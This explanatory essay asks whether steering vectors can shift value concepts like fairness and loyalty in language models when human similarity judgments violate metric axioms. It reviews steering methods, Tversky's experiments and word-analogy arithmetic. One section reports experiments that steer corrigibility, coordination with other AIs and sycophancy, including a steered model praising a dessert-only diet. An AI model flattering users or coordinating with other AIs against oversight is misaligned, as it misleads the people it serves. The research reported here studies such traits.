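# Can value-laden concepts be steered with vector arithmetic if human similarity is not metric?

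## Steering vectors, metric similarity and the argument that links them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. Researchers find a vector (a list of numbers) that corresponds to a concept and add it to the model's internal state while the model runs. Adding a vector for cheerfulness should make the text more cheerful, and adding one for loyalty should make the model give loyalty more weight in its advice. Since 2023, researchers have tried the method on sentiment, refusal, flattery and, more recently, moral values.

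Steering seems to presuppose that concepts have positions in a space, so that adding the right vector moves a representation from one to another. Psychologists have disputed this view of concepts since 1977, when Amos Tversky argued that people's judgments of similarity do not behave like distances. A distance is the same in both directions, but people may judge one thing to be more like a second than the second is like the first. If human concepts such as fairness and loyalty do not fit into a space, changing a model's values by vector arithmetic may be a mistake, depending on what "fit into a space" means and how much of a space's structure steering uses.

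### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) write the step at one layer as H(ℓ) = B(ℓ)H(ℓ−1), where the block B at layer ℓ takes the vectors from the previous layer and returns new ones. Inside the block, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an older model used in early steering work, an activation has 1,600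 numbers.

Attention mixes information from the surrounding text into a word's activation, so a model represents *cruel* as a different point in each text where the word occurs, and at each layer.

Researchers mostly compare two vectors by cosine similarity. They multiply the matching coordinates, add up the products and divide the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Neither the vectors' lengths nor their order affects the result.

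The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. It grew out of work on word vectors, where king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen, and its present wording comes from a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. Counterexamples are evidence against the strong form. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is very hard to refute, since its defenders can always reply that other features are directions.

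Lee and colleagues propose to state the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts at a time. The choice of feature alone can decide the outcome. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of a network that plays the board game Othello could tell white discs from black only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but could tell the player's own discs from the opponent's 99 per cent of the time. So there may be no general answer to whether "loyalty" is linear. It may be linear in the middle layers of a particular model when defined by one set of multiple-choice questions, but not when defined by another dataset.

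A linear classifier, or probe, may recover a feature from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that feature to produce its output. To show that the model uses it, someone has to change the activations, as steering does, and observe the output. The best-known formal account of the hypothesis, published by Kiho Park and colleagues in 2024, connects probing and steering through a specially chosen inner product, but its proofs cover only the final layer. As Lee and colleagues note, experimenters usually find steering most effective in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. The theory therefore makes steering somewhat more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works in the layers where people use it.

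### Concepts that describe and evaluate

Calling something fair, loyal or cruel usually means taking a side, unlike naming a day of the week. Philosophers divide such value-laden concepts into thin and thick. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate with little description. Thick concepts, such as cruel, selfish, tactful and courageous, combine evaluation with more description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a selfish act is bad in some way, but a bad act is selfish only if the agent also puts herself before others to some degree. The term "thick" comes from Bernard Williams, who in 1985 described the use of these concepts as both guided by the world and a guide to action.

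Philosophers disagree over whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. The parts of *lewd* seem separable, at least sometimes. A person may accept that something is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it, and will then avoid the word or put it in scare quotes. Other philosophers argue that nobody can state the descriptive part of many thick concepts on its own, because knowing which new cases the word covers requires grasping the evaluation.

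Whether description and evaluation are separable matters in practice to anyone who builds a steering vector. Suppose a manager shares a bonus equally in one short text and keeps it in another. The texts differ both in what happens and in the verdict most readers would reach. A vector computed from many such texts could make a model talk more about equal shares, approve more of whatever it is talking about, or both. A researcher can separate these effects by writing texts that hold the act fixed and vary only the verdict, but only if description and evaluation are separable. Otherwise, no set of texts will isolate either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that two societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it, so someone has to decide which society's concept the texts will illustrate.

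### Making a steering vector

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from a single contrast pair, two texts meant to differ only in the concept of interest. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second from the first. They then added the difference at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. The prompt "I hate you because" led to an insult without the vector and a declaration of love with it. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90 per cent of its completions, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector.

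One pair is a noisy basis for a vector. Love and hate differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, in frequency and in the phrases they occur in. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore used hundreds of pairs and averaged. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question twice over, once with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and once with the other letter. They took the activation at the letter, so that the two texts in a pair differed by one token. If aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the text with the concept in pair i and aᵢ⁻ the activation for the text without it, then for n pairs

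v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

This mean difference is the steering vector. To use it, one replaces an activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the dose. A positive dose should bring out the concept and a negative one suppress it. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying them all and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

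Most later methods are variations on this. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) sorts them by the number of contrast examples, the layer and token position from which they take activations, and any further linear step, such as finding the direction along which the pair differences vary most. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, automate the writing of the contrast examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a researcher supplies only a plain-language description of a trait, and the vector is again a difference between two means. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses persona vectors to audit open models for behaviours that prompting alone does not reveal.

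The subtraction isolates the concept only if the pairs differ in nothing else. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which uses the same two formulas, lists other features that tend to vary: length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. Any of these that varies consistently across the pairs remains in v after averaging.

Small choices in how a steering vector is computed also have large effects. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested 512 concepts in five classes: fears, attachments to places, personas, fields of expertise and moods. About 75 per cent of the vectors for fears steered the model successfully when they were computed from the token that opens the header of the assistant's turn, but only about 10 per cent did when they were computed from the token that closes it. For moods the closing token worked better, with 99 per cent success against 73 per cent for the opening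 token. Few of these concepts are values, but a failed attempt to steer fairness is likewise weak evidence about the geometry of fairness until the experimenter has tried other tokens and layers.

### A two-dimensional example

A two-dimensional example with two contrast pairs shows what averaging does. In the first pair, the text without the concept is at (0, 0) and the text with it is at (2, 0). In the second, the corresponding texts are at (0, −1) and (2, −1). Both differences are (2, 0), so their mean is (2, 0), and adding it at a dose of 1 moves each text without the concept exactly onto its partner.

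Suppose the other pair instead runs from (0, −1) to (0, 1), so its difference is (0, 2). The mean of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), and its cosine with each of them is 2 / (2 × √2), or 0.71. Adding this mean to the text at (0, 0) moves it to (1, 1). The intended movement was 2 units horizontally and none vertically, but the text moves 1 unit in each direction. Changing the dose α does not help, because the gap between α(1, 1) and (2, 0) is smallest at α = 1. That gap is 1.41, compared with 2 without steering.

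A linear probe would not detect that no single offset fits both pairs. The line x + y = 0.5 separates the two texts with the concept from the two without it, so the probe would score 100 per cent. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also makes the general point that classes may be linearly separable without a consistent direction for turning one into the other.

The steering vector can still work despite the cosine of 0.71, depending on the readout, the computation that turns the activation into output. If the later layers respond only to the sum of the two coordinates, adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or their average, (1, 1), raises that sum by 2, so the average works as well as either difference. If the later layers instead respond to the horizontal coordinate in one kind of text and the vertical coordinate in the other, the average has half the effect of the matching difference in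 each.

To check which case is closer, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean vector. High values in a narrow band indicate that the pairs agree on a direction, and a wide spread indicates that they do not. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give a statistical reason for averaging. They treat the pair differences as noisy samples scattered around one true direction. Under that assumption, the best estimate of the direction is the sum of the differences, each scaled to the same length. The scaling keeps a single long difference from dominating. With (2, 0) and (0, 20), for example, the plain mean is (1, 10), which has a cosine of only 0.10 with the shorter difference. But if the pairs for loyalty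 point in two directions because there are two kinds of loyalty, the formula still returns one vector, somewhere between them.

### The metric axioms and the argument

A metric is a rule that assigns a distance d to every pair of points and satisfies three axioms:

- d(x, y) is zero when x and y are the same point, and only then.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

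Ordinary straight-line distance satisfies all the metric axioms. Cosine similarity is not a distance, and the obvious way to turn it into one, subtracting it from 1, violates the triangle inequality. For three vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, one minus the cosine is about 0.29 for each neighbouring pair, or about 0.59 in total, but it is 1 between the first vector and the last. The angle itself does satisfy the triangle inequality, which is why *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) attributes to cosine both symmetry and an analogue of the triangle inequality. Both measures therefore impose constraints that human judgments do not always satisfy. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) summarises Tversky's case as being that people systematically violate minimality (the psychologists' version of the axiom about zero distance), symmetry and the triangle inequality.

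From here the argument against steering values runs as follows.

1. Human judgments of similarity break the metric axioms.
2. Distances in a vector space obey the metric axioms.
3. So human concepts, values included, are not points in a vector space.
4. So adding a fixed offset to a model's activations cannot move the model along a human value.

The closest published discussion is in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* by Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025). They call the debate that Tversky began directly relevant to AI systems that represent information as vectors, and add that accounts of analogy as vector addition face similar criticism. They draw no conclusion about steering, but they list manipulating internal features among the useful ways to find out what a model's representations do.

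Both premises are reasonable, but the two inferences are problematic. People produce similarity judgments by applying some process to what they have stored. We can infer from non-metric judgments that the stored concepts are not points only if we assume that this process simply reports distances. Cognitive scientists call this kind of assumption a linking hypothesis. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) discusses the version that treats distances in a model's representational space as a proxy for human judgments. It finds that this version needs substantial assumptions, because the choice of layer, how the text is tokenized and how a category is represented can each change which items come out as similar.

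The last step has a different kind of gap, because it moves from human concepts to a model's activations, which are vectors whatever form human concepts take. Steering works if adding some direction to those activations changes the model's output in a way that people would recognise as fairer or more loyal. That might happen even if the model's internal geometry is quite unlike the structure of human concepts. To rule this out, the argument would also have to show that a model can express a human value only if it stores the value the way humans do.

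### What steering itself requires

Human psychology aside, a vector must meet four conditions to count as a way of steering a value. The same vector must work from different starting points, and reversing its sign must reverse its effect. Adding a larger multiple of it must produce a larger effect, at least within some range. It must also change the named concept more than it changes neighbouring concepts.

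Averaging over pairs makes little sense unless different starting points share a common offset. *Do vision models know that three is three?* states a strict version of this requirement, in which one fixed vector must account for the change from value a to value b in every pair of inputs that differ only in that respect. Steering requires less, as the example of the summed coordinates showed, but its effect on the output must at least carry over from one context to the next. There is already some reason to doubt that it does. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed when it was recomputed with the model prompted to play different characters. These changes accompanied differences in how well steering worked.

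Panickssery and colleagues ran an early test of sign and dose. The table shows the average probability, over 50 test questions, that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer matching each behaviour with the vector subtracted, absent and added. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction or modification, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

| Behaviour | Dose −1 | Dose 0 | Dose +1 |
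|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the corrigibility vector raises the corrigibility score, and subtracting it lowers the score. For coordination with other AIs, addition clearly raises the score but subtraction hardly lowers it, while for refusal, subtraction clearly lowers the score but addition hardly raises it. Adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector both lower the sycophancy score. Yet in a free-form conversation with the smaller model, the sycophancy vector had the expected effect. The model praised a user's plan to eat nothing but dessert when the multiplier was 2 and advised against it when the multiplier was −2. The form of the question is part of the measurement and can determine whether a vector seems to work.

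Adding −v cancels v in the activations, but it does not necessarily have the opposite effect on the model's behaviour, because everything above the chosen layer is nonlinear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a project that built persona vectors for the Big Five, the five broad dimensions by which psychologists describe personality. The project extracted two vectors per dimension, one for each pole. Five vectors would have been enough if changing the sign always worked, so the project evidently did not rely on it. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so a dose-response curve for a value can be meaningful only over the range in which the model still writes sensibly.

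Specificity, the requirement that steering one concept leave neighbouring concepts unchanged, is the hardest to meet for values. In the formal theory, it is part of the definition. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the condition causal selectivity and writes it as Pr(z | ℓ + αℓₘ) = Pr(z | ℓ), meaning that adding any multiple of the vector for attribute m leaves the probability of another attribute z unchanged. Nguyen and Leng explain that Park's version covers only causally separable concepts, for which every combination of the two is well defined. The sex of a noun's referent and the language of the noun are separable, since English and French both have words for kings and for queens. Fairness and loyalty are a harder case. A person can be both loyal and fair, but someone who gives a job to an old friend over a better candidate has often been loyal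 by being unfair. When two values are connected in this way, a vector that changed one without affecting the other would misrepresent both. It is more reasonable to expect the steered value to change more than competing values, and to measure the difference.

None of these four requirements depends on how similar two concepts are, or on whether similarity is the same in both directions. Steering adds displacements, which have a direction. If the step from disloyal to loyal is v, the step back is −v. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this precise. When the coordinates of the activation space are stretched, sheared or shifted, the steering vector changes along with the space, and equal offsets stay equal. This requires no notion of length or angle, whereas cosines do depend on one, and most stretches alter them.

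The two-dimensional example shows how much rescaling can change cosines. If we stretch the horizontal axis tenfold and the next layer undoes the stretch, the model's output stays the same. The differences (2, 0) and (0, 2) become (20, 0) and (0, 2), and their mean becomes (10, 1). The mean's cosines with the two differences were both 0.71 and are now 0.995 and 0.10, yet the vector steers the model exactly as it did before. In real models, only some vectors can be rescaled this way. Yao and colleagues find this freedom in the query and key vectors inside the attention step. The same rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, so cosines between steering vectors there remain usable as evidence about steering, although steering itself never computes a cosine.

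The psychological findings could still matter indirectly. One explanation for asymmetric similarity judgments is that people attend to different features depending on what they are comparing. If values work like that, so that what counts as loyal depends on who owes loyalty to whom, then the difference between a loyal text and a disloyal one may also vary, and pairs drawn from families, armies and firms may yield different offsets. That would be a real obstacle to steering, and comparing the offsets is the way to check for it.

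## Evidence that human similarity judgments break the metric axioms

Before 1977, most psychologists who analysed similarity treated it as distance on a map. They asked people how alike items such as colours or animals were, then computed positions that put more similar items closer together. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) objected that every such map assumes the metric axioms, and that people's judgments cast doubt on all three. The evidence is much stronger against some axioms than others. Tversky called minimality "somewhat problematic", symmetry "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling".

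### Minimality and the triangle inequality

Minimality implies that everything is equally similar to itself. But in recognition experiments, people who see the same item twice answer "same" more readily for some items than for others, and they sometimes mistake an item for a different one more often than they recognise it. Tversky acknowledges that these results break the axiom only if the rate of such answers measures similarity. Anyone who thinks some items are just harder to see can keep the axiom.

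Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If dissimilarity were a metric distance, the triangle inequality would require Jamaica and Russia to be fairly close, because each is close to Cuba.

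Tversky gives no ratings for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and concedes that ratings could not easily refute the triangle inequality. If people rated the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba at 2, of Cuba and Russia at 2, and of Jamaica and Russia at 9, the ratings would violate the inequality, because 9 is more than 2 + 2. But the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every rating gives 7, 7 and 14, which satisfy the inequality exactly, and adding a large enough constant will make any set of ratings satisfy it. The example is more convincing as evidence that people change the basis of comparison from one pair to the next, here from geography to politics.

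### Comparing countries in both orders

Tversky tested symmetry with Itamar Gati. They chose 21 pairs of countries in which one seemed more prominent than the other, such as the United States and Mexico. They asked 69 Israeli students to pick the more prominent country in each pair, and more than two thirds agreed with the researchers on every pair but one. Another 69 students chose whether they would rather say that the first country is similar to the second or that the second is similar to the first. In all 21 pairs, most students preferred the sentence that put the less prominent country first. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse.

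*Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978) tested whether order affects direct ratings of similarity as well as preferences between sentences. Two groups of 77 students rated the same pairs of countries from 1 to 20, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. The similarity of North Korea to China averaged about 14.2, and that of China to North Korea 13.1. Students also rated Mexico more similar to the United States (7.6) than the United States to Mexico (6.5). Ratings for Poland and the Soviet Union showed practically no difference, and those for Japan and the Philippines went slightly the other way. Over all pairs, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the more prominent country came second. This difference was statistically reliable but only about 2 per cent of the scale's range, whereas the preference between sentences was nearly unanimous for many pairs.

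When other students rated how different the countries were, the asymmetry reversed, as expected. They rated the prominent country as more different from its partner than the partner was from it, by 0.63 points on average. Similarity ratings for sixteen pairs of geometric figures were also asymmetric, by 0.56 points.

Errors of perception are separate evidence, and they depend less on how people understand the word "similar". Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed two block letters on a screen and asked 32 people whether they were identical. One letter, which people knew in advance, was the standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the roles were reversed. Tversky found a similar pattern in older data on Morse code from 598 people. In 336 of 555 comparisons, people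 confused two signals more often when the shorter one came first, and in 181, more often when the longer one did.

Word association is also asymmetric. *Leopard* is more likely to make people think of *tiger* than the reverse. But *tiger* is also the more common word, so it comes to mind more easily whatever the prompt. If people chose their answers by multiplying a symmetric similarity by how common each word is, they would produce the same asymmetry. Tversky accepts that this availability matters, particularly when people have to come up with the answer themselves, but suggests that the direction of the implied comparison also contributes. Association is therefore weaker evidence against symmetry than ratings or letter confusions, where the experimenter supplies both items.

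### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative to distance represents each thing as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

Here A∩B contains the features that a and b share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the nonnegative weights θ, α and β depend on the task. Tversky derived the formula from assumptions about how people rank similarities. He assumed that similarity depends only on these three sets, and that it rises when two things gain shared features or lose distinctive ones, which is why E is more similar to F than to I. He also assumed that the combined effect of any two of the sets on the ranking does not depend on the third. The proof uses two further technical assumptions.

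To explain asymmetry, Tversky adds that people asked how similar a is to b concentrate on a, the subject of the question. Its distinctive features then count for more, so α is larger than β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that North Korea and China share 5 equally salient features, that North Korea has 3 of its own and that China has 8. Let θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then

s(North Korea, China) = 5 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.0

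s(China, North Korea) = 5 − 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = −2.0.

The scale has no natural zero, so the negative score does not mean that China has less than no similarity to North Korea. The meaningful quantity is the gap of 3.0, which equals (α − β) × (8 − 3). The gap disappears if the two countries' distinctive features are equally salient or if α equals β. Tversky expects α and β to be equal when the question has no direction, as in "How similar are North Korea and China to each other?" With both weights at 0.5, the score is −0.5 whichever country comes first.

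Under the model, a pair can also be both more similar and more different than another pair if people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. In one test, 67 per cent of a group of students said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70 per cent of another group said that the two Germanys were more different. The students knew a lot about both Germanys, so they could think of many shared features and many distinctive ones.

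Tversky tested feature matching more directly with 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds. One group rated how similar the vehicles were, and another listed their features. A combination of shared and distinctive features, weighted by how many people mentioned them, correlated 0.87 with the ratings. This is good evidence that both kinds of feature matter, but it doesn't bear on asymmetry because the comparisons had no direction. For the countries, Tversky and Gati measured prominence and did not count features.

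### How robust the asymmetry is

In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend Tversky's finding that similarity judgments are asymmetric, but had trouble replicating it. In their first experiment, 84 American students rated the similarity of 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals from 1 to 9. The country pairs averaged 5.48 when the more prominent country came second and 5.39 when it came first. For students who saw the same pairs mixed with pairs of other things, such as toys and tools, the averages were 5.48 and 5.52. Neither difference was reliable, and the five pairs taken from Tversky's list showed no asymmetry either.

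A second experiment used 30 varied pairs, such as surgeon and butcher, and 261 students. Among those who only rated similarity, the average ratings for the two orders were 4.60 and 4.54. Prominence was less clear than in the Israeli studies, where the country that students called more prominent was almost always the one they preferred to put second. In Aguilar and Medin's data, prominence judgments and order preferences hardly agreed.

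Aguilar and Medin finally obtained an asymmetry by using the 12 pairs with the clearest difference in prominence and asking each person to rate both orders, one immediately after the other. The average rating was 4.22 with the prominent item second and 3.97 with it first, and 9 of the 12 pairs went in the predicted direction. Tversky's result held for a similar proportion, 15 of 21 pairs. Asking for both ratings in a row makes the direction hard to miss, but it may also suggest to people that their answers should differ. Aguilar and Medin also repeated another team's experiment, which had found a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries, and got a difference of less than a tenth of a point.

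Word order affected what people thought about, but not their similarity ratings. Students who listed features while judging similarity gave more distinctive features for the first item than for the second, an average of 57.1 per pair against 51.1. The contrast model assumes this shift of attention.

Similarity judgments are sometimes asymmetric, so the first premise of the argument against steering is true in that sense, but the asymmetry in ratings is small and hard to reproduce. Tversky and Gati called their own effects "relatively small" and thought a map could still usefully describe similarity data, just as surveyors use plane geometry for short distances although the earth is round. They denied only that such a map is an adequate psychological theory.

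### What people compare

The contrast model takes the features of each thing as given, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman had argued in 1972 that any two things are alike in countless ways, so "similar" means little until someone says in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity is flexible but argue that comparing two things does much to determine which respects count.

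In one of their experiments, 24 students described what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One could be seen as having three prongs or four, depending on whether a bump at the side counted as a prong. Students tended to see three prongs when the drawing it was paired with clearly had three, and four when that drawing had four. On average, 15.75 descriptions per set of drawings matched the paired drawing in this way and 4.86 went against it. People therefore settled some of the ambiguous drawing's features during the comparison, rather than matching a fixed list.

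The direction of a comparison can also influence which shared features people think of. When 36 students listed what pairs of things had in common, they were more likely to mention that both are found on farms when comparing dogs to cows than when comparing cows to dogs. Two judges agreed that 368 of the listed features were more typical of the second item and 312 of the first. The effect is modest, and the instructions encouraged it by telling students to consider the second item before starting their lists. Medin and colleagues report that it also appeared in later work without that instruction, but Aguilar and Medin found no reliable tendency of this kind. If the effect is real, the contrast model needs a further change to let the shared features vary with the order of comparison. In the worked example, North Korea and China share the same 5 features in both orders.

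Bowdle and Gentner (1997), in *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, explain the preferred order without assuming that similarity itself is asymmetric. In their account, called structural alignment, people match the parts of two things so that the relations between the parts also match, then carry over to the first thing whatever else they know about the second that connects with the matched structure. For example, "Saddam Hussein is similar to Adolf Hitler" invites the listener to apply to Hussein what they know about Hitler. A comparison is more informative when the item with the richer and more coherent structure comes second, so people should prefer that order.

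To test this, they wrote pairs of very similar stories in which one story made less sense than the other. In the coherent version of one story, a devout monk spills his food, is dismayed because he thinks wasting food is a sin, and fasts for a week. One weaker version left out the reason for the fast, another gave a reason that did not fit, and a third muddled the order of events. The 48 students preferred to say that the less coherent story was similar to the more coherent one, rather than the reverse. In a later experiment that set the two explanations against each other, coherence predicted the preferred order, but the number of distinctive features did not.

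This account fits the uneven results for countries fairly well. If the order of a comparison depends mainly on what the speaker wants to convey, people could strongly prefer one sentence over the other and still give nearly the same similarity rating in both directions. The account explains less well the results for letters flashed on a screen, where nobody is trying to convey anything. Other psychologists still model similarity as distance but add a separate bias for each item, which can also produce asymmetric judgments.

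### The effect of the other options

Context is a different problem for a fixed map, on which the distance between two points does not depend on what else is being compared. Tversky and Gati asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed one of the three countries between the groups.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
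|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that define those groups. When Poland is on the list, it pairs with Hungary as a communist country, leaving Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, it pairs with Sweden, leaving Austria with Hungary. The effect was unusually large for Austria. Across 20 such sets of countries, replacing the third option changed the choices by 9 percentage points on average.

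A simpler explanation, which psychologists call substitution, could account for at least part of the change. Some students may think that Austria resembles the Nordic countries and split their votes between Sweden and Norway when both are available. Sweden then loses votes even though nobody's view of its similarity to Austria has changed. In the extreme case, everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, giving Sweden 40 per cent of the votes. This is 9 points below the 49 per cent it received alongside Poland, so substitution could account for up to 26 of the 35 points that Sweden lost.

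Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations in four studies with preregistered analyses. Two studies used Tversky's countries, updated for states that no longer existed, and two used face drawings from another of his experiments. Participants first chose the most similar option, as in the original, and then ranked all three. The ranking shows whether a participant placed Sweden above Hungary, regardless of where they placed Norway.

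The choices reproduced Tversky's pattern, with an average effect of 4.75 percentage points, but the rankings did not. In the rankings, the effect was −1.2 and 1.2 points in the two country studies, and 0.09 standard deviations over all four studies (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.25). The exception was an online study with faces, where an effect of 17.5 points remained, although there was no effect in the same test with Dutch students. Evers and Lakens suggest that the exception was either a fluke or a sign that the effect occurs only when people can see the relevant features. Tversky's original data offer some support for the second explanation. When the options included one frowning face, 44 per cent of students chose it as most similar to a neutral face. When they included two, only 20 per cent chose either one, a drop that substitution cannot explain.

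Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues argue in *Context effects in similarity judgments* that the effect is hard to reproduce because an opposite effect competes with it. They showed 210 people a spiral and asked which of three others was most similar to it. Two of the options were equally good matches, one larger than the target and one smaller, and the researchers varied the size of the third. When the third spiral was about as good a match as the option on its side of the target, fewer people chose that option. When the third was a clearly worse match, more people chose that option, which substitution cannot explain. A second experiment with lines of different lengths found the same reversal when the third line was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter. Consumers show the same pattern when a shop adds an inferior product to its range, so the effect may come from how people choose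 rather than from how similar things seem to them.

Ratings avoid the problem of divided votes, because each pair gets its own number. Medin and colleagues had 63 students rate the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 9. Black and white received 2.2 when they appeared alone and 4.0 when students compared black with red at the same time. The rating for black and red rose much less, from 4.2 to 4.9. Over eight sets of this kind, opposites rose from 4.5 to 5.5 and the other pairs from 5.0 to 5.3. Medin and colleagues suggest that black and white on their own draw attention to the one dimension on which they differ, whereas red reminds people that both are colours without a hue. Eight sets is a small sample, but the average rise for opposites is four times the asymmetry that Aguilar and Medin eventually found on the same nine-point scale, so context is a more serious problem for a fixed map than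 the direction of comparison.

### From countries to moral terms

Participants in these experiments compared countries, animals, vehicles, drawings and letters. None were asked to rate how similar fairness is to loyalty, or cruelty to selfishness, so extending the results to values assumes that people judge similarity between values in the same way.

The nearest example is a set of verb ratings by the linguist Charles Fillmore, which Medin and colleagues cite. Fillmore judged *acquit* similar to *clear* because they are synonyms, *acquit* similar to *convict* because they are alternative outcomes of the same kind, and *apologize* similar to *forgive* because people apologize to be forgiven. A single similarity rating doesn't show which of these three relations the judge had in mind. These are one person's judgments, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

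The direction of a comparison can change the evaluation it conveys even when it does not change similarity ratings. Medin and colleagues point out that saying surgeons are like butchers criticises surgeons, while saying butchers are like surgeons compliments butchers. Structural alignment explains this easily, since listeners apply what they know about the second profession to the first. The example does not require surgeons to be closer to butchers than butchers are to surgeons.

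The contrast model predicts that if honesty is more prominent than tact, people should judge tact more similar to honesty than honesty is to tact, as long as the question asks how similar one is to the other. Going by the results for countries, the difference would probably be small. The findings on context suggest a larger effect. *Cruel* and *kind* are opposites, like black and white, but people may find them more alike when they also have to compare *cruel* with *tall*, because it is then more noticeable that *cruel* and *kind* both describe ways of treating others.

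## How word analogies by vector arithmetic succeed and fail

Similarity ratings compare two things, whereas steering uses the difference between them and assumes that the same difference turns up elsewhere. Researchers tested this assumption on words about a decade before they tested it on values. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that king minus man plus woman gives a vector close to queen. They used a program that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur around it in a large collection of text. The example follows the parallelogram rule, under which A is to B as C is to D when B minus A equals D minus C.

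The parallelogram rule holds far less often than the famous examples suggest, and the usual test hides many of its failures. If it held for most words, that would be a good reason to expect one offset for fairness and another for loyalty.

### The standard procedure

Mikolov's procedure, usually called 3CosAdd, completes analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to ___", such as "man is to woman as king is to ___".

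1. Scale all word vectors to length 1.
2. Compute b − a + c, here woman − man + king.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to the result.
4. Discard a, b and c from the ranking.
5. Return the word at the top.

Because every vector has length 1, step 3 ranks the candidates in the same order as scoring each candidate d by cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c). Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg noted in 2014 that this amounts to looking for a word that is similar to woman and king but not to man. A word can fit that description without completing a parallelogram.

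A two-dimensional example shows how step 4 can produce a correct answer. Suppose king is at (10, 0), queen at (10, 4), prince at (10, −5), man at (2, 8) and woman at (2, 9). (Leaving out step 1 simplifies the sums and doesn't change the outcome.) Woman minus man is (0, 1) but queen minus king is (0, 4), so these words violate the parallelogram rule. Adding (0, 1) to king gives (10, 1), whose cosine is 0.995 with king, 0.961 with queen and 0.845 with prince. King is the nearest word, but step 4 removes it, so the procedure returns queen. It would have returned queen without any arithmetic, because queen is the nearest other word to king.

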